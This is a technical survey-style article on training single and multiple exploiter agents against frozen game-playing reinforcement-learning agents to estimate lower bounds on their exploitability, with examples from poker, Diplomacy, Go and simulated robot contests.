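# Diverse Populations of Exploiters versus Single Exploiters in Testing Trained Agents

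## What an exploiter measures, and why train more than one

In machine learning, an exploiter is an agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The victim is a finished agent, such as a Go program, a simulated footballer or a chatbot. The tester freezes the victim so that it stops learning, then has the exploiter play it repeatedly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated humanoid robots, in a contest where a runner has to get past a blocker. Their exploiter played the blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. Although the runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against capable opponents, it fell over without the blocker touching it.

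A tester trains an exploiter against an agent, called the victim, to look for the worst that can happen to it, which ordinary opponents may never reveal. The tester can train one exploiter or a population of them against the same victim. A population takes more compute, but it can help in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may show that the victim can lose by a larger margin than was known, or it may find more ways to make the victim lose.

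### Freezing the victim

Most exploiters are trained by reinforcement learning. The learner takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The standard theory assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change. An opponent that is also learning breaks that assumption. In rock-paper-scissors, if one side starts to favour rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the two can continue this cycle indefinitely.

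Freezing the victim removes the trouble, and Gleave and colleagues set out the reduction formally. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game passes from state s to state s′ when the exploiter does a and the victim does b. Let v(b | s) be the probability that the frozen victim does b in state s. From the exploiter's seat, the game now moves from s to s′ with probability

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ v(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over every action b open to the victim.

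With the victim's policy held fixed, its choices are just another source of chance in the environment. The exploiter therefore faces a one-player problem, and a policy that earns the maximum possible reward in it is a best response to the victim. The exploiter can be trained by playing games against the victim, without access to its weights.

Solving the one-player problem also takes much less training than producing the victim did. Gleave and colleagues trained each exploiter for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) test agents for Battleship and the card game Goofspiel, and they give each exploiter a tenth as many learning steps as their longest-trained victims.

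### Exploitability, and why a learned figure is a floor

The definition of exploitability belongs to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(e, v) for the average winnings of exploiter e against victim v, and w for the value of the game, meaning what the exploiter's seat would win on average if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of the victim is then

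E(v) = max u(e, v) − w, with the maximum taken over every possible exploiter e.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Perfect play gives w = 0. Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. No strategy does better, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. An exploiter that has learned to mix paper and rock equally averages 0.125, and one that has learned to always play rock averages 0.

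Both of these lesser exploiters give a lower bound on E(v). Since E(v) is the maximum over all exploiters, u(e, v) − w can never exceed it, whichever e the training produced. The bound holds for the exploiter's true average winnings, which a finite run of games only estimates, so Holeček and Lisý play 100,000 games with each exploiter. When w is unknown, testers can add the best-response winnings from both seats, because one seat's value is the negative of the other's and the two cancel.

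*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) uses this inequality to measure exploitability in many games. Its exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In card games, it samples the victim's hidden cards from their exact probabilities given the victim's bets. In Leduc poker, which is small enough to solve exactly, the exploiter won 98% of what a perfect best response wins against a player who moves at random. Small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, allow the same kind of check. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for a version with two five-faced dice, which is more than ten thousand times the size of Leduc.

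Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is becoming feasible for larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) released exact computations for five large games. But no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points and Go around 10^170, so the only figure available for either game is a lower bound found by training an exploiter.

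A floor on exploitability is much better evidence that an agent is weak than that it is sturdy. An exploiter that wins heavily shows that the victim is exploitable, but if it wins little, the victim may be sturdy or the search may have been poor. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes exploiters trained against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They earned about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, and less and less against later ones. That probably reflects real improvement in Solly, but earnings would also drop if a fixed kind of exploiter were failing to keep up with a cleverer opponent. Holeček and Lisý partly guard against this by flagging any result where the exploiters earn less than the victim earns against a copy of itself, since the search has then clearly fallen short.

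An exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on how much an agent can lose, and results against the poker program Slumbot show that this bound can be far too low. The exploiter built by Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against a reconstruction of the 2016 version. An older method, local best response, looks only a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a rule of thumb. Against the original 2016 program, it won 522 or 763 in the same units, depending on which bet sizes it could use. When it was restricted to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, it won as much as 4,020, several times more than before, and this could not have been inferred from the 763.

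The measure is less reliable outside zero-sum games. Gleave and colleagues point out that in a cooperative activity like driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, so a collision is not necessarily evidence of a flaw.

### Why one run can settle on one weakness

A new exploiter plays more or less at random. When something it does eventually wins a game, training makes that behaviour more likely, so the exploiter repeats it more often and tries other things less. It can end up in a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse, even though a very different policy would win more.

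A toy case shows how easily this happens. Suppose a victim has two weaknesses, and attacking the first always earns a reward of 0.6 while attacking the second always earns 0.9. The exploiter keeps a score for each attack, both starting at zero, and picks an attack with probability proportional to e raised to its score. After each game, the training rule divides the reward by the probability of the attack that was chosen and adds the result to that attack's score. If the exploiter picks the poorer attack first, the probability of picking it again rises from 50% to 77%, then to 88% after a second pick in a row and 93% after a third. Multiplying the probabilities of picking the poorer attack every time gives a 29% chance that the exploiter never tries the better one, however long training lasts.

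The rule in this example is the natural policy gradient, a prototype for PPO, the method that Gleave and colleagues and Holeček and Lisý use to train their exploiters. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that under this rule every available action, including the worst, has some chance of becoming the only one the learner plays. They attribute this to a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. The plain policy gradient avoids this problem in the same setting, but its speed is limited, because without outside information no method that is certain to reach the optimum can close the gap faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The proofs cover problems with a single decision and noise-free rewards. Real games have neither property, but the mechanism hardly seems to depend on them.

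The obvious remedy is to repeat the training. In the toy case, five independent runs would all miss the better attack about once in 500 tries. Repetition helps little, however, if the better attack takes a long and exact sequence of moves that random play almost never produces, because all five runs will very likely miss it.

It matters which local optimum an exploiter reaches in training, whereas it matters little for, say, an image classifier. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue that two local optima in reinforcement learning can be substantially different strategies. This makes it a poor assumption there, though a common one in the rest of deep learning, that local optima are nearly as good as the global one and it doesn't matter which one training finds. They also note that large populations trained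 in parallel often end up with strategies that look identical. Testers therefore have to build in differences between exploiters rather than rely on population size alone.

### Four ways to make exploiters differ

- The seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and chance events. Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters per victim on different seeds and kept the best.
- The starting weights, when the tester chooses them instead of leaving them to chance. Timbers and colleagues first trained a Go exploiter against a weakened victim, then carried its network over to stronger versions.
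- The objective. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) describes training under randomly drawn payoffs, so that different runs settle on different strategies.
- Novelty pressure, a reward or selection rule that favours unfamiliar behaviour. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) adds bonuses that push the exploiter towards states it has not visited.

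Exploiters trained with and without a head start differ a good deal in strength. In the Go experiment, exploiters without the head start won roughly 20% of games against one victim and 40% against another, both built on the AlphaZero recipe. Each victim examined 800 simulated continuations before a move. The researchers then cut this to a single simulation, trained an exploiter against the weakened victim, and raised the number in stages back to 800. This exploiter won around 90% of its games. Some of the increase may come from the additional stages of training rather than the starting weights, but the test now makes the victim look far more vulnerable.

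A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour can draw the exploiter away from winning. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by switching between two rewards. They train one policy at a time and compare each game it plays with the policies already found. If the game is different enough, the policy receives the ordinary reward; otherwise, it receives only a reward for being different. On a hard StarCraft II map, this method produced six visibly distinct winning strategies in six rounds.

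### A higher bound or a longer list

Whether a population raises the lower bound is a separate question from whether it finds more distinct weaknesses, since it could do either without the other.

Holeček and Lisý directly compare the best of several exploiters with the average. They train ten exploiters for each of the two seats, identical except for the seed, and add the largest winnings from each seat to get what they call a "budgeted lower bound". For their least exploitable Battleship agent, this was 0.817, a third higher than the 0.612 they got by averaging over the ten exploiters. But it took ten times as much training as a single run, and the comparison doesn't show how well one run ten times as long would have done. The gain is slight in another case. For games with very many agents, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports the best result from three exploiters trained by different methods,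 two of which each reached at least 94% of the third's result.

None of these figures shows whether the exploiters beat the victim in ten ways or in one. Coverage is the number of distinct weaknesses that a set of exploiters has found in the victim, and counting them requires a definition of when two weaknesses are distinct. A second exploiter may raise the bound without adding to coverage, by using the first one's trick more skilfully. If it instead finds a new trick that wins less often, coverage increases but the bound stays the same.

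Two chess agents can be equally exploitable even if one is much harder to beat. Suppose one agent plays perfectly except in an obscure line, which an opponent of either colour can force and which the agent always loses, and another resigns on its first move. A best response beats both in every game, so both have the highest possible exploitability. Yet the first might go undefeated for years, while anybody can beat the second. If the first agent's losing line takes eight exact moves from the opponent, with thirty legal choices at each, an opponent playing at random will find it about once in 656 billion games. An agent with twenty such lines would have the same exploitability, and once an exploiter had found one, finding the other nineteen would not change the figure.

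Timbers and colleagues gave a small, real example of this in Leduc poker. They compared a player that always folds, with an exploitability of 1, and a player that had run seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm, with an exploitability of 1.01. Although the two were almost equally exploitable, the exploiter had a harder time learning to beat the second player.

Coverage can matter more than the lower bound when the goal is to repair the victim. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that did not stand up, and that blocker's win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new exploiter against the repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat and tripping the runner. The repair had removed one weakness, but the lower bound alone would show no improvement. The new exploiter also beat the original runner, so the second weakness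 had probably been there from the start, and a more varied first set of exploiters might have found it before the repair.

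## How the results of several exploiters combine

Suppose a tester has trained K exploiters against the same frozen victim, with true average winnings u₁, u₂, …, u_K, and let w again be the value of the game. Each uᵢ − w is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and the largest is the best bound they provide. Adding another exploiter can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a weak exploiter wastes only the compute used to train it.

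The mean is also a valid lower bound, but it can't be higher than the maximum. If three exploiters win 40%, 50% and 75% of their games, the victim loses 75% of its games against the strongest one. The mean of 55% describes the result of a typical training run, so it reflects the training method more than the victim.

Drawing an exploiter at random before each game doesn't help either. Random mixing is useful against an opponent that learns, because it makes the next game hard to predict, but a frozen victim doesn't learn. If the mixture uses exploiter i with probability pᵢ, it wins p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p_Ku_K on average, and this average can't exceed the largest uᵢ.

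With a perfect training method, a population would add nothing to the bound, because a single run would return a best response and no other exploiter could win more. A population therefore improves the bound only when training falls short, for example when a run settles in a local optimum. Even with perfect training, a population could add to coverage, because a victim may have several best responses that exploit different weaknesses.

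### What a novelty reward can cost

There is a simple limit on how much a novelty reward can reduce an exploiter's winnings. Let n(e) be a novelty score between 0 and N for exploiter e, measured against the exploiters already found, and let λ be the weight of novelty in the reward. Training now tries to maximise u(e) + λn(e). Let e′ be the exploiter that maximises this sum, and let b be a best response, which maximises u alone. Since no exploiter has a larger sum than e′,

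u(e′) + λn(e′) ≥ u(b) + λn(b).

Rearranging gives

u(b) − u(e′) ≤ λ(n(e′) − n(b)) ≤ λN,

because two scores between 0 and N differ by at most N. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and novelty runs from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.1, the novelty reward can cost up to ten percentage points of win rate. The cost is that high only if the best response is completely familiar and the learner prefers a completely new exploiter that wins ten points less often.

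Real training doesn't reach the maximum of either reward. If it stops at a distance d below the best possible sum, the same steps give a shortfall in winnings of at most λN + d. An exploiter trained only to win has no λN term, but its d may be large because it got stuck early. A novelty reward improves the bound when it gets the learner unstuck and reduces d by more than λN. The tester can limit the harm from the novelty reward by scoring every exploiter on its winnings alone and by training at least one exploiter without it.

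### Switching between exploits

So far, a population has done no better than its best member. It can do much better if its members win in different circumstances and an exploiter can tell which circumstances it is in. Suppose a game has two openings, which occur equally often and which both players can see. Exploiter A wins 90% of games after the first opening and 20% after the second, while exploiter B wins 30% and 80%. Each wins 55% overall, and so does any random mixture of the two. An exploiter that plays as A after the first opening and as B after the second wins 90% and 80% of those games, or 85% overall.

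The switching exploiter is itself a policy that anybody could play against the victim, so its 85% is a valid lower bound. Here, a longer list of weaknesses raises the bound by 30 points, although neither exploiter looked better than the other. The gain depends on which openings the weaknesses follow. If A won 90% and B won 80% after the first opening, and both won 20% after the second, B would add a second way of winning, but switching would win no more than A's 55%.

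The sum also assumes that the openings stay equally common whichever exploiter is playing. That holds if chance or the victim picks the opening. But if A's own early moves bring about the first opening, playing those moves every time wins 90%, which is better than switching.

A combined exploiter can also switch between individual exploiters during a game. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule for this called generalised policy improvement. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be what exploiter i would win on average if it took action a in state s and then followed its own policy. At each move, the combined exploiter compares these values across all exploiters and available actions, and takes the action with the highest value.

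This rule can produce moves that none of the original exploiters would make. Suppose that in some position A would play a move worth 0.6 and B a move worth 0.5, but B would average 0.7 if it were first made to play a third move. The combined exploiter plays the third move. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) notes that, in general, the rule can in principle produce many more policies than a scheme that uses the original policies one after another.

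Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the combined policy does at least as well as every original policy from every state. It does strictly better if there are two states with no best original policy in common. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, this reduction is 2, in a game where a win may be worth only 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would require errors no larger than 0.0005.

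A tester doesn't have to rely on the guarantee, however. The combined exploiter is a legal player, so its true winnings are a lower bound on how much the agent can lose, even if the estimates that guide it are bad. If it is weaker than one of the original exploiters, the tester reports the original's winnings instead.

The values must all measure the same reward. An exploiter trained with a novelty bonus predicts winnings and bonuses together, so its values aren't comparable with those of an exploiter trained only to win. Barreto and colleagues designed their method for tasks that share an environment but differ in their rewards. They write the reward as a weighted sum of several features and have the agent predict the future total of each feature separately. If the features were winnings and novelty, setting the weight on novelty to zero would give the value of each move in winnings alone,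 without further training. Their experiments were on navigation and a simulated robot arm, so using the method to combine exploiters is an extrapolation. However, the theorem covers any one-player problem, including play against a frozen victim.

### Wins counted in hindsight

A switching exploiter has to choose based on what it can observe at the time. Counting a game as won if any of the exploiters won it ignores this condition and can overstate the win rate that switching would achieve. By that count, three exploiters that each win half their games, independently of one another, would have a combined win rate of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

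The share of episodes that at least one exploiter wins can exceed the win rate of any possible single opponent, so it is not a lower bound on how often the victim can lose to one opponent. For example, if the victim secretly tosses a fair coin and the exploiter has to call it, no policy can win more than 50% of the time, and the victim cannot be exploited. Yet if three exploiters call independently at random, at least one of them is right in 87.5% of tosses. If one exploiter always calls heads and another always calls tails, the share reaches 100%.

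The three ways of combining results always fall in the same order. Let Xᵢ be exploiter i's result in a game, o what an exploiter can observe before choosing how to play, and E an average over games. Then

max E[Xᵢ] ≤ E[max E[Xᵢ | o]] ≤ E[max Xᵢ],

with each maximum taken over the exploiters. On the left is the best single exploiter, in the middle is the switching exploiter and on the right is the count in hindsight. In the example with two openings, these are 55%, 85% and, if A's and B's results are independent within each opening, 88.5%. The last 3.5 points come from knowing how the games ended.

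An exploiter's access to the victim can also introduce hindsight. The exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* therefore works from sampled hidden cards. If it used the real cards, it would learn to play as if it could see them, which a best response isn't allowed to do.

Testing victims that randomize their moves requires a similar precaution. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests an agent for Diplomacy, a board game in which players write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. The agent recalculates its move probabilities each turn, and the calculation is partly random. The exploiter may run this calculation three times and average the results, but the agent acts on a fourth, independent run. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) likewise recommends drawing a new sample for the victim's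 actual move when the tester has to estimate the victim's move probabilities by sampling.

The count in hindsight is a fair measure if an attacker gets three attempts and needs only one success, but then a single exploiter should get three attempts too. If it wins half its games, independently each time, it would also succeed 87.5% of the time, so the population would have no advantage.

### One long run or several short ones

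An extra exploiter can't lower the maximum, but it takes compute from the others if the training budget is fixed. Whether splitting the budget helps depends on whether success is limited more by the number of runs or by their length. Suppose 30% of training runs find a certain exploit by 10 million steps and the rest never find it. With a budget of 50 million steps, five runs of 10 million find the exploit with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. One run of 50 million finds it with probability only 0.3, because the extra 40 million steps don't help a run that can't find it. But if the successful runs need 50 million steps, the single long run still succeeds with probability 0.3, while the five short ones find nothing.

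A tester rarely knows which case applies. If these are the only two possibilities, five short runs are better when the tester gives the 10-million case a probability above about 36%, since 0.36 × 0.83 is about 0.3.

More generally, whether to restart an unsuccessful run depends on how its chance of success in the next million steps changes with age. If the chance falls, because the run is probably stuck, the tester should stop it and start another. If the chance rises, because the skill takes time to build, the tester should let the run continue. If the chance stays the same, splitting the budget makes no difference. An exploiter's chance probably rises while it is learning and falls once it reaches a plateau.

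Computer scientists have studied the same problem for randomised programs whose running time varies between runs. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Restarting it every second reduces the average time to success to 100 seconds. If the running time is instead spread evenly between two values, restarting never helps.

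If the tester knows how likely a run is to succeed within any given time, the best plan is always to stop each unsuccessful run at the same cut-off and start a new one. With cut-off t, the average total time is at most t divided by the probability that a run succeeds within t. For the exploit that takes 10 million steps, this limit is 10/0.3, or about 33 million steps. For the one that takes 50 million, it is 167 million, so a budget of 50 million was too small.

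In 1993, Luby and colleagues devised a scheme for choosing run lengths when the odds are unknown. As Ashur and Har-Peled present it, the scheme uses runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, then the same seven lengths again followed by an 8, and so on. Each time it finishes a run of a new length, it has spent equal time on every length used so far. The first 15 runs, for example, include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. If the ideal plan would take an average time T, this scheme takes on the order of T log T, and no scheme that starts without knowing the odds can do better in general. Ashur and Har-Peled show that a simpler rule does as well: draw the length t of each run at random with probability proportional to 1/t².

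If one unit is 10 million steps, Luby's scheme starts with short runs that suit the easier exploit. It doesn't complete a run long enough for the harder one until it has used 320 million steps in total. A tester who knew the threshold would need considerably fewer steps, but five runs of fixed length would have kept missing the exploit however often the tester repeated them.

The usual way to train a population is to start a fixed number of runs and continue them all for the same length of time. Ashur and Har-Peled call the corresponding plan for programs "the most lazy approach" and point out that it isn't competitive in the worst case. With 100 parallel copies of the program that finishes with probability 1/100, there is a 37% chance that none will ever finish. A better plan is to pause and save a run at its cut-off, then resume it when the schedule next includes a longer run. This works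 well for exploiters because saving one requires little more than storing its network and training state.

The theory doesn't fit exploiters perfectly, because a tester can easily tell when a program has finished but not when an exploiter has found the best available exploit. The tester can get around this by setting a target in advance, such as a 90% win rate, and counting any run that reaches it as a success. The schedule is then a sensible way to look for an exploit of that strength, but it gives no reason to think there isn't a stronger one.

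### Why the winner needs fresh games

The tester estimates each exploiter's true average winnings from its score over a limited number of games. One exploiter's score is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of several scores is biased upwards, because the exploiter that achieved it has probably been lucky.

Suppose ten exploiters each have a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 games. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best exploiter appears to win about 58% of its games. With a hundred exploiters, the figure would be about 62.5%. If no policy can win more than half its games against this victim, the tester's reported "lower bound" is higher than the true value, and the error grows with the number of exploiters.

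The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of games and then score it on a new set. The chosen exploiter may not be the best one, but its new score is an unbiased estimate of its true win rate. For a lower bound with 97.5% confidence, the tester should subtract about 10 points from a score near 50% on 100 new games, or about 3 points if there are 1,000. Without new games, the margin must allow for all ten exploiters at once, which raises it to about 14 points on the original 100. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. With the 100,000 games per exploiter that Holeček and Lisý play, the best of ten equal exploiters would score only about a quarter of a point too high.

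A switching exploiter is especially prone to this bias if the tester builds it from a table of past results. The tester picks the best-scoring exploiter for each opening separately, often from only a few games apiece, and each choice favours exploiters that got lucky.

The same bias can affect an exploiter's choice of moves. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) use a procedure called sampled best response, which draws some candidate moves, scores each against a sample of the other players' possible moves, and plays the candidate with the highest average score. They also tested it in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. When the sample of opposing moves was small, the procedure did best with only two to four candidates. They suggest this may be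 because the maximum of a few crude estimates contains less error than the maximum of many. With larger samples, more candidates improved the results. In a version closer to their full training method, extra candidates generally helped even when the sample was small.

### Reporting the best exploiter found

Researchers who test Diplomacy agents generally follow the maximum rule. Bakhtin and colleagues trained three kinds of exploiter against their agent, DORA, in a two-player version of the game, where DORA had beaten top human players. The first, a standard reinforcement learner that treated DORA as part of the environment, won 77.0% of games. The second started from DORA's own networks and continued training while DORA stayed fixed, and it won 90.5%. The third was a restricted form of the second that could learn to judge positions better but not to propose better moves, and it won 65.7%.

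Evenly matched players would win 50% each, so all three figures show that DORA is exploitable. The bound is 90.5%, and reporting the mean of 77.7% instead would have understated it by almost 13 points. The standard errors are around half a point, so the differences between these exploiters are far too large to be explained by luck in the scoring. Starting from the victim's own networks and learning new moves evidently mattered a great deal.

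Bakhtin and colleagues then let DORA search for additional moves during play, and the strongest exploiter's win rate fell to 85.8%. They take this as a reduction in exploitability, though strictly only the lower bound on exploitability has fallen. They didn't run the standard learner against the new version because it would have required too much computation.

Anthony and colleagues tested agents in seven-player Diplomacy by having one exploiter play against six copies of the victim. Equal play would give the exploiter a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. They report two figures for each victim. The first is for an exploiter that uses the same supporting networks for every victim. The second is for the best exploiter they found for that victim, usually one that used the victim's own estimates of who was winning. The strongest exploiters reached a 48% win rate.

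The victims rank differently on the two figures. Anthony and colleagues compared agents from three training methods, IBR, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2. Against the common exploiter at its largest sample size, FPPI-1 looked by far the most exploitable, with a lower bound of 0.262, compared with 0.140 for FPPI-2 and 0.129 for IBR. The best exploiters found gave the highest value for FPPI-2, at 0.411, compared with 0.364 for FPPI-1 and 0.341 for IBR.

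For a single victim, testers should report the best exploiter found, because it gives the highest lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. Comparing victims is harder, because a victim will tend to look worse if testers have searched longer or more cleverly for its weaknesses. Testing every victim with a common exploiter removes that difference in effort, but measures only how well each victim resists one kind of attack. Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could score well on this measure without being good at the game, for instance by all playing prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who departs from them.

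Even the moves a tester allows an exploiter can change the result in an unexpected direction. An example is local best response, the short-sighted poker method that won such different amounts from Slumbot. It picks the most promising move from a menu, assuming that both sides will then check or call to the end. Lisý and Bowling ran it with several menus against five poker programs. The smallest menu allowed only folding and calling. A menu of four added a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, and the largest offered 56 bet sizes. In some tests, they also made the exploiter check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds. The table shows its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

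| Victim | Fold or call, all rounds | 56 bets, all rounds | Menu of four, last two rounds | 56 bets, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with full card information | −424 | 1,607 | −536 | 2,403 |

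In play over all rounds, local best response won more from both Hyperborean programs when it could only fold or call than when it had the largest set of actions. The difference is far outside the margin of error for the 2013 program and just outside it for the 2014 one. A true best response could never do worse with the largest set, because that set includes every action in the smallest. *Approximate Exploitability* lists this anomaly among the method's drawbacks.

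Lisý and Bowling explain that an exploiter can do worse with more bets available because it chooses greedily. It bets heavily as soon as a bet looks profitable, before later cards give it more information, or it makes the victim fold before there is much money to win. Extra bets give it more chances to make these mistakes.

The effect is clear against a victim that always calls. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the exploiter bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half. Later cards sometimes lower that chance, and it averages 34 big blinds per hand. When it has to wait until the last two rounds to bet,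 it averages 49.

No menu was best against every program. The 56 bets in the last two rounds gave the highest bound for three of the five programs, but the menu of four did better against Slumbot. Against Hyperborean 2014, a menu of the bets that the program itself had used in training gave the highest result, 4,789, but its lead over the 56 bets was within the margin of error. Since each version of the exploiter is a legal player, the tester can run them all and keep the largest result, with the usual allowance for luck. That allowance hardly matters here, because even at the bottom of its margin of error, the best result against Act1, the least exploitable of the four competition programs, is 3,180, more than four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

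The last program in the table shows what can happen when a tester relies on one version. It distinguishes every possible hand of cards but trained with only the menu of four options. An exploiter with the same menu lost 536 to it, which is useless as a lower bound because exploitability is never below zero. A full best response with those four options would have won 90. With 56 bets, local best response won 2,403, because the program responded poorly to bet sizes it had never trained on.

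## Simulated robot contests: random seeds and exploration bonuses

The blocker that beat a runner by lying on the ground came from experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Gleave and colleagues used four contests, each between two robots.

- You Shall Not Pass: a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner fails.
- Kick and Defend: a kicker takes a penalty, and the goalie wins if the ball stays out and the goalie stays near the goal.
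- Sumo Humans: two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls is the winner.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest, with four-legged robots.

A team at OpenAI had trained the victims: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ant wrestlers. The team used self-play, in which an agent practises against old versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Each robot senses the positions of its opponent's joints, so an exploiter can change what the victim senses just by moving its own body.

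The exploiter started from random weights and received one reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave and colleagues trained it for 20 million steps because further training brought diminishing returns, and each run took about eight hours on four processor cores. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave recalled thinking the approach could not work, because the exploiter had to beat a very good victim without easier opponents to learn from, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

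### How much the same attack varies

For each victim, Gleave and colleagues plot the median win rate of the five seeds with a band from the worst to the best, but they don't give numbers for the band. The 86% win rate in You Shall Not Pass is the best seed's score over 1,000 games. If all five exploiters were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate the result by only about 1.3 percentage points, so luck in the scoring explains very little of the 86%.

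Luck in training may explain more, because other researchers have run the same attack in You Shall Not Pass and reported lower win rates. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated blog post by the Safe RL Team, reports 71%. Two papers ran the attack for comparison with stronger ones they propose. *IMAP* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 59.64%, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports 51%. The 35-point range reflects differences in software and settings as well as seeds, so it is only a rough guide to how another seed might change the result. A tester who ran the attack once and got 51% would have thought the exploiter hardly better than an ordinary blocker, which wins 47%.

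Results also vary between victims trained with the same recipe. In Sumo Humans, an exploiter that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The exploiters for the other two victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did against the same victims. The Safe RL Team got 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. For two of these victims, the best lower bound comes from an ordinary opponent, so a tester should include ordinary opponents when taking the maximum.

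The 88% also depends on a change to the rules. OpenAI's version recorded a draw when a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss.

In Sumo Ants, the exploiters did poorly against all four victims. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant's body gives the exploiter less influence over what the victim observes, since the victim senses 15 numbers describing its opponent's position instead of 24. But Gleave told Filan that ants are also physically more stable, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

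Training runs from five seeds differ less than they might, because they all begin with a robot that moves at random and soon falls over. Exploits that work from the ground are close to that starting point, which is probably part of why training found them. Gleave and colleagues also continued training ordinary opponents against the fixed victim. These opponents already won a good share of their games, but according to the interview they didn't improve further. Gleave suspected that random starts miss exploits too, since most of what a new exploiter tries has no chance against a capable victim.

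In the penalty shootout, there may be missed exploits that a kicker could use against a goalie. A goalie wins if no goal is scored, so it only has to make the kicker malfunction. A kicker would have to make the goalie fall and then score, and reinforcement learning is generally bad at finding two-stage plans. Gleave and colleagues concentrated on exploiting kickers after early trials went slightly better that way, so their results provide little evidence about how exploitable the goalies are.

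### The weakness behind the first one

To find out how the exploiter was winning as the blocker, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of its position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The runner had been losing 86% of games to the exploiter but now won 99%. When they hid an ordinary blocker instead, the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The exploiter was evidently winning through what the runner sensed, not by getting in its way. Looking strange was not enough to win, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

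To repair the runner, Gleave and colleagues retrained two copies of it, one only against the exploiter and the other against either the exploiter or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game. Both copies learned to resist the exploiter, but the one trained only against the exploiter could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. The other copy did better, but an ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

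The new exploiters for these copies won by tripping the runner, and they also beat the original runner. Tripping relies on contact, so the repair had fixed the confusion but not a physical weakness.

It isn't clear why the original five seeds didn't reveal the tripping exploit. Confusing the runner may have been so much easier to learn that every run converged on it. But the published description covers only the best of the five, so another seed may have learned to trip the runner and been left out because it won slightly less often. Keeping only the best exploiter can discard evidence about the range of exploits the seeds found.

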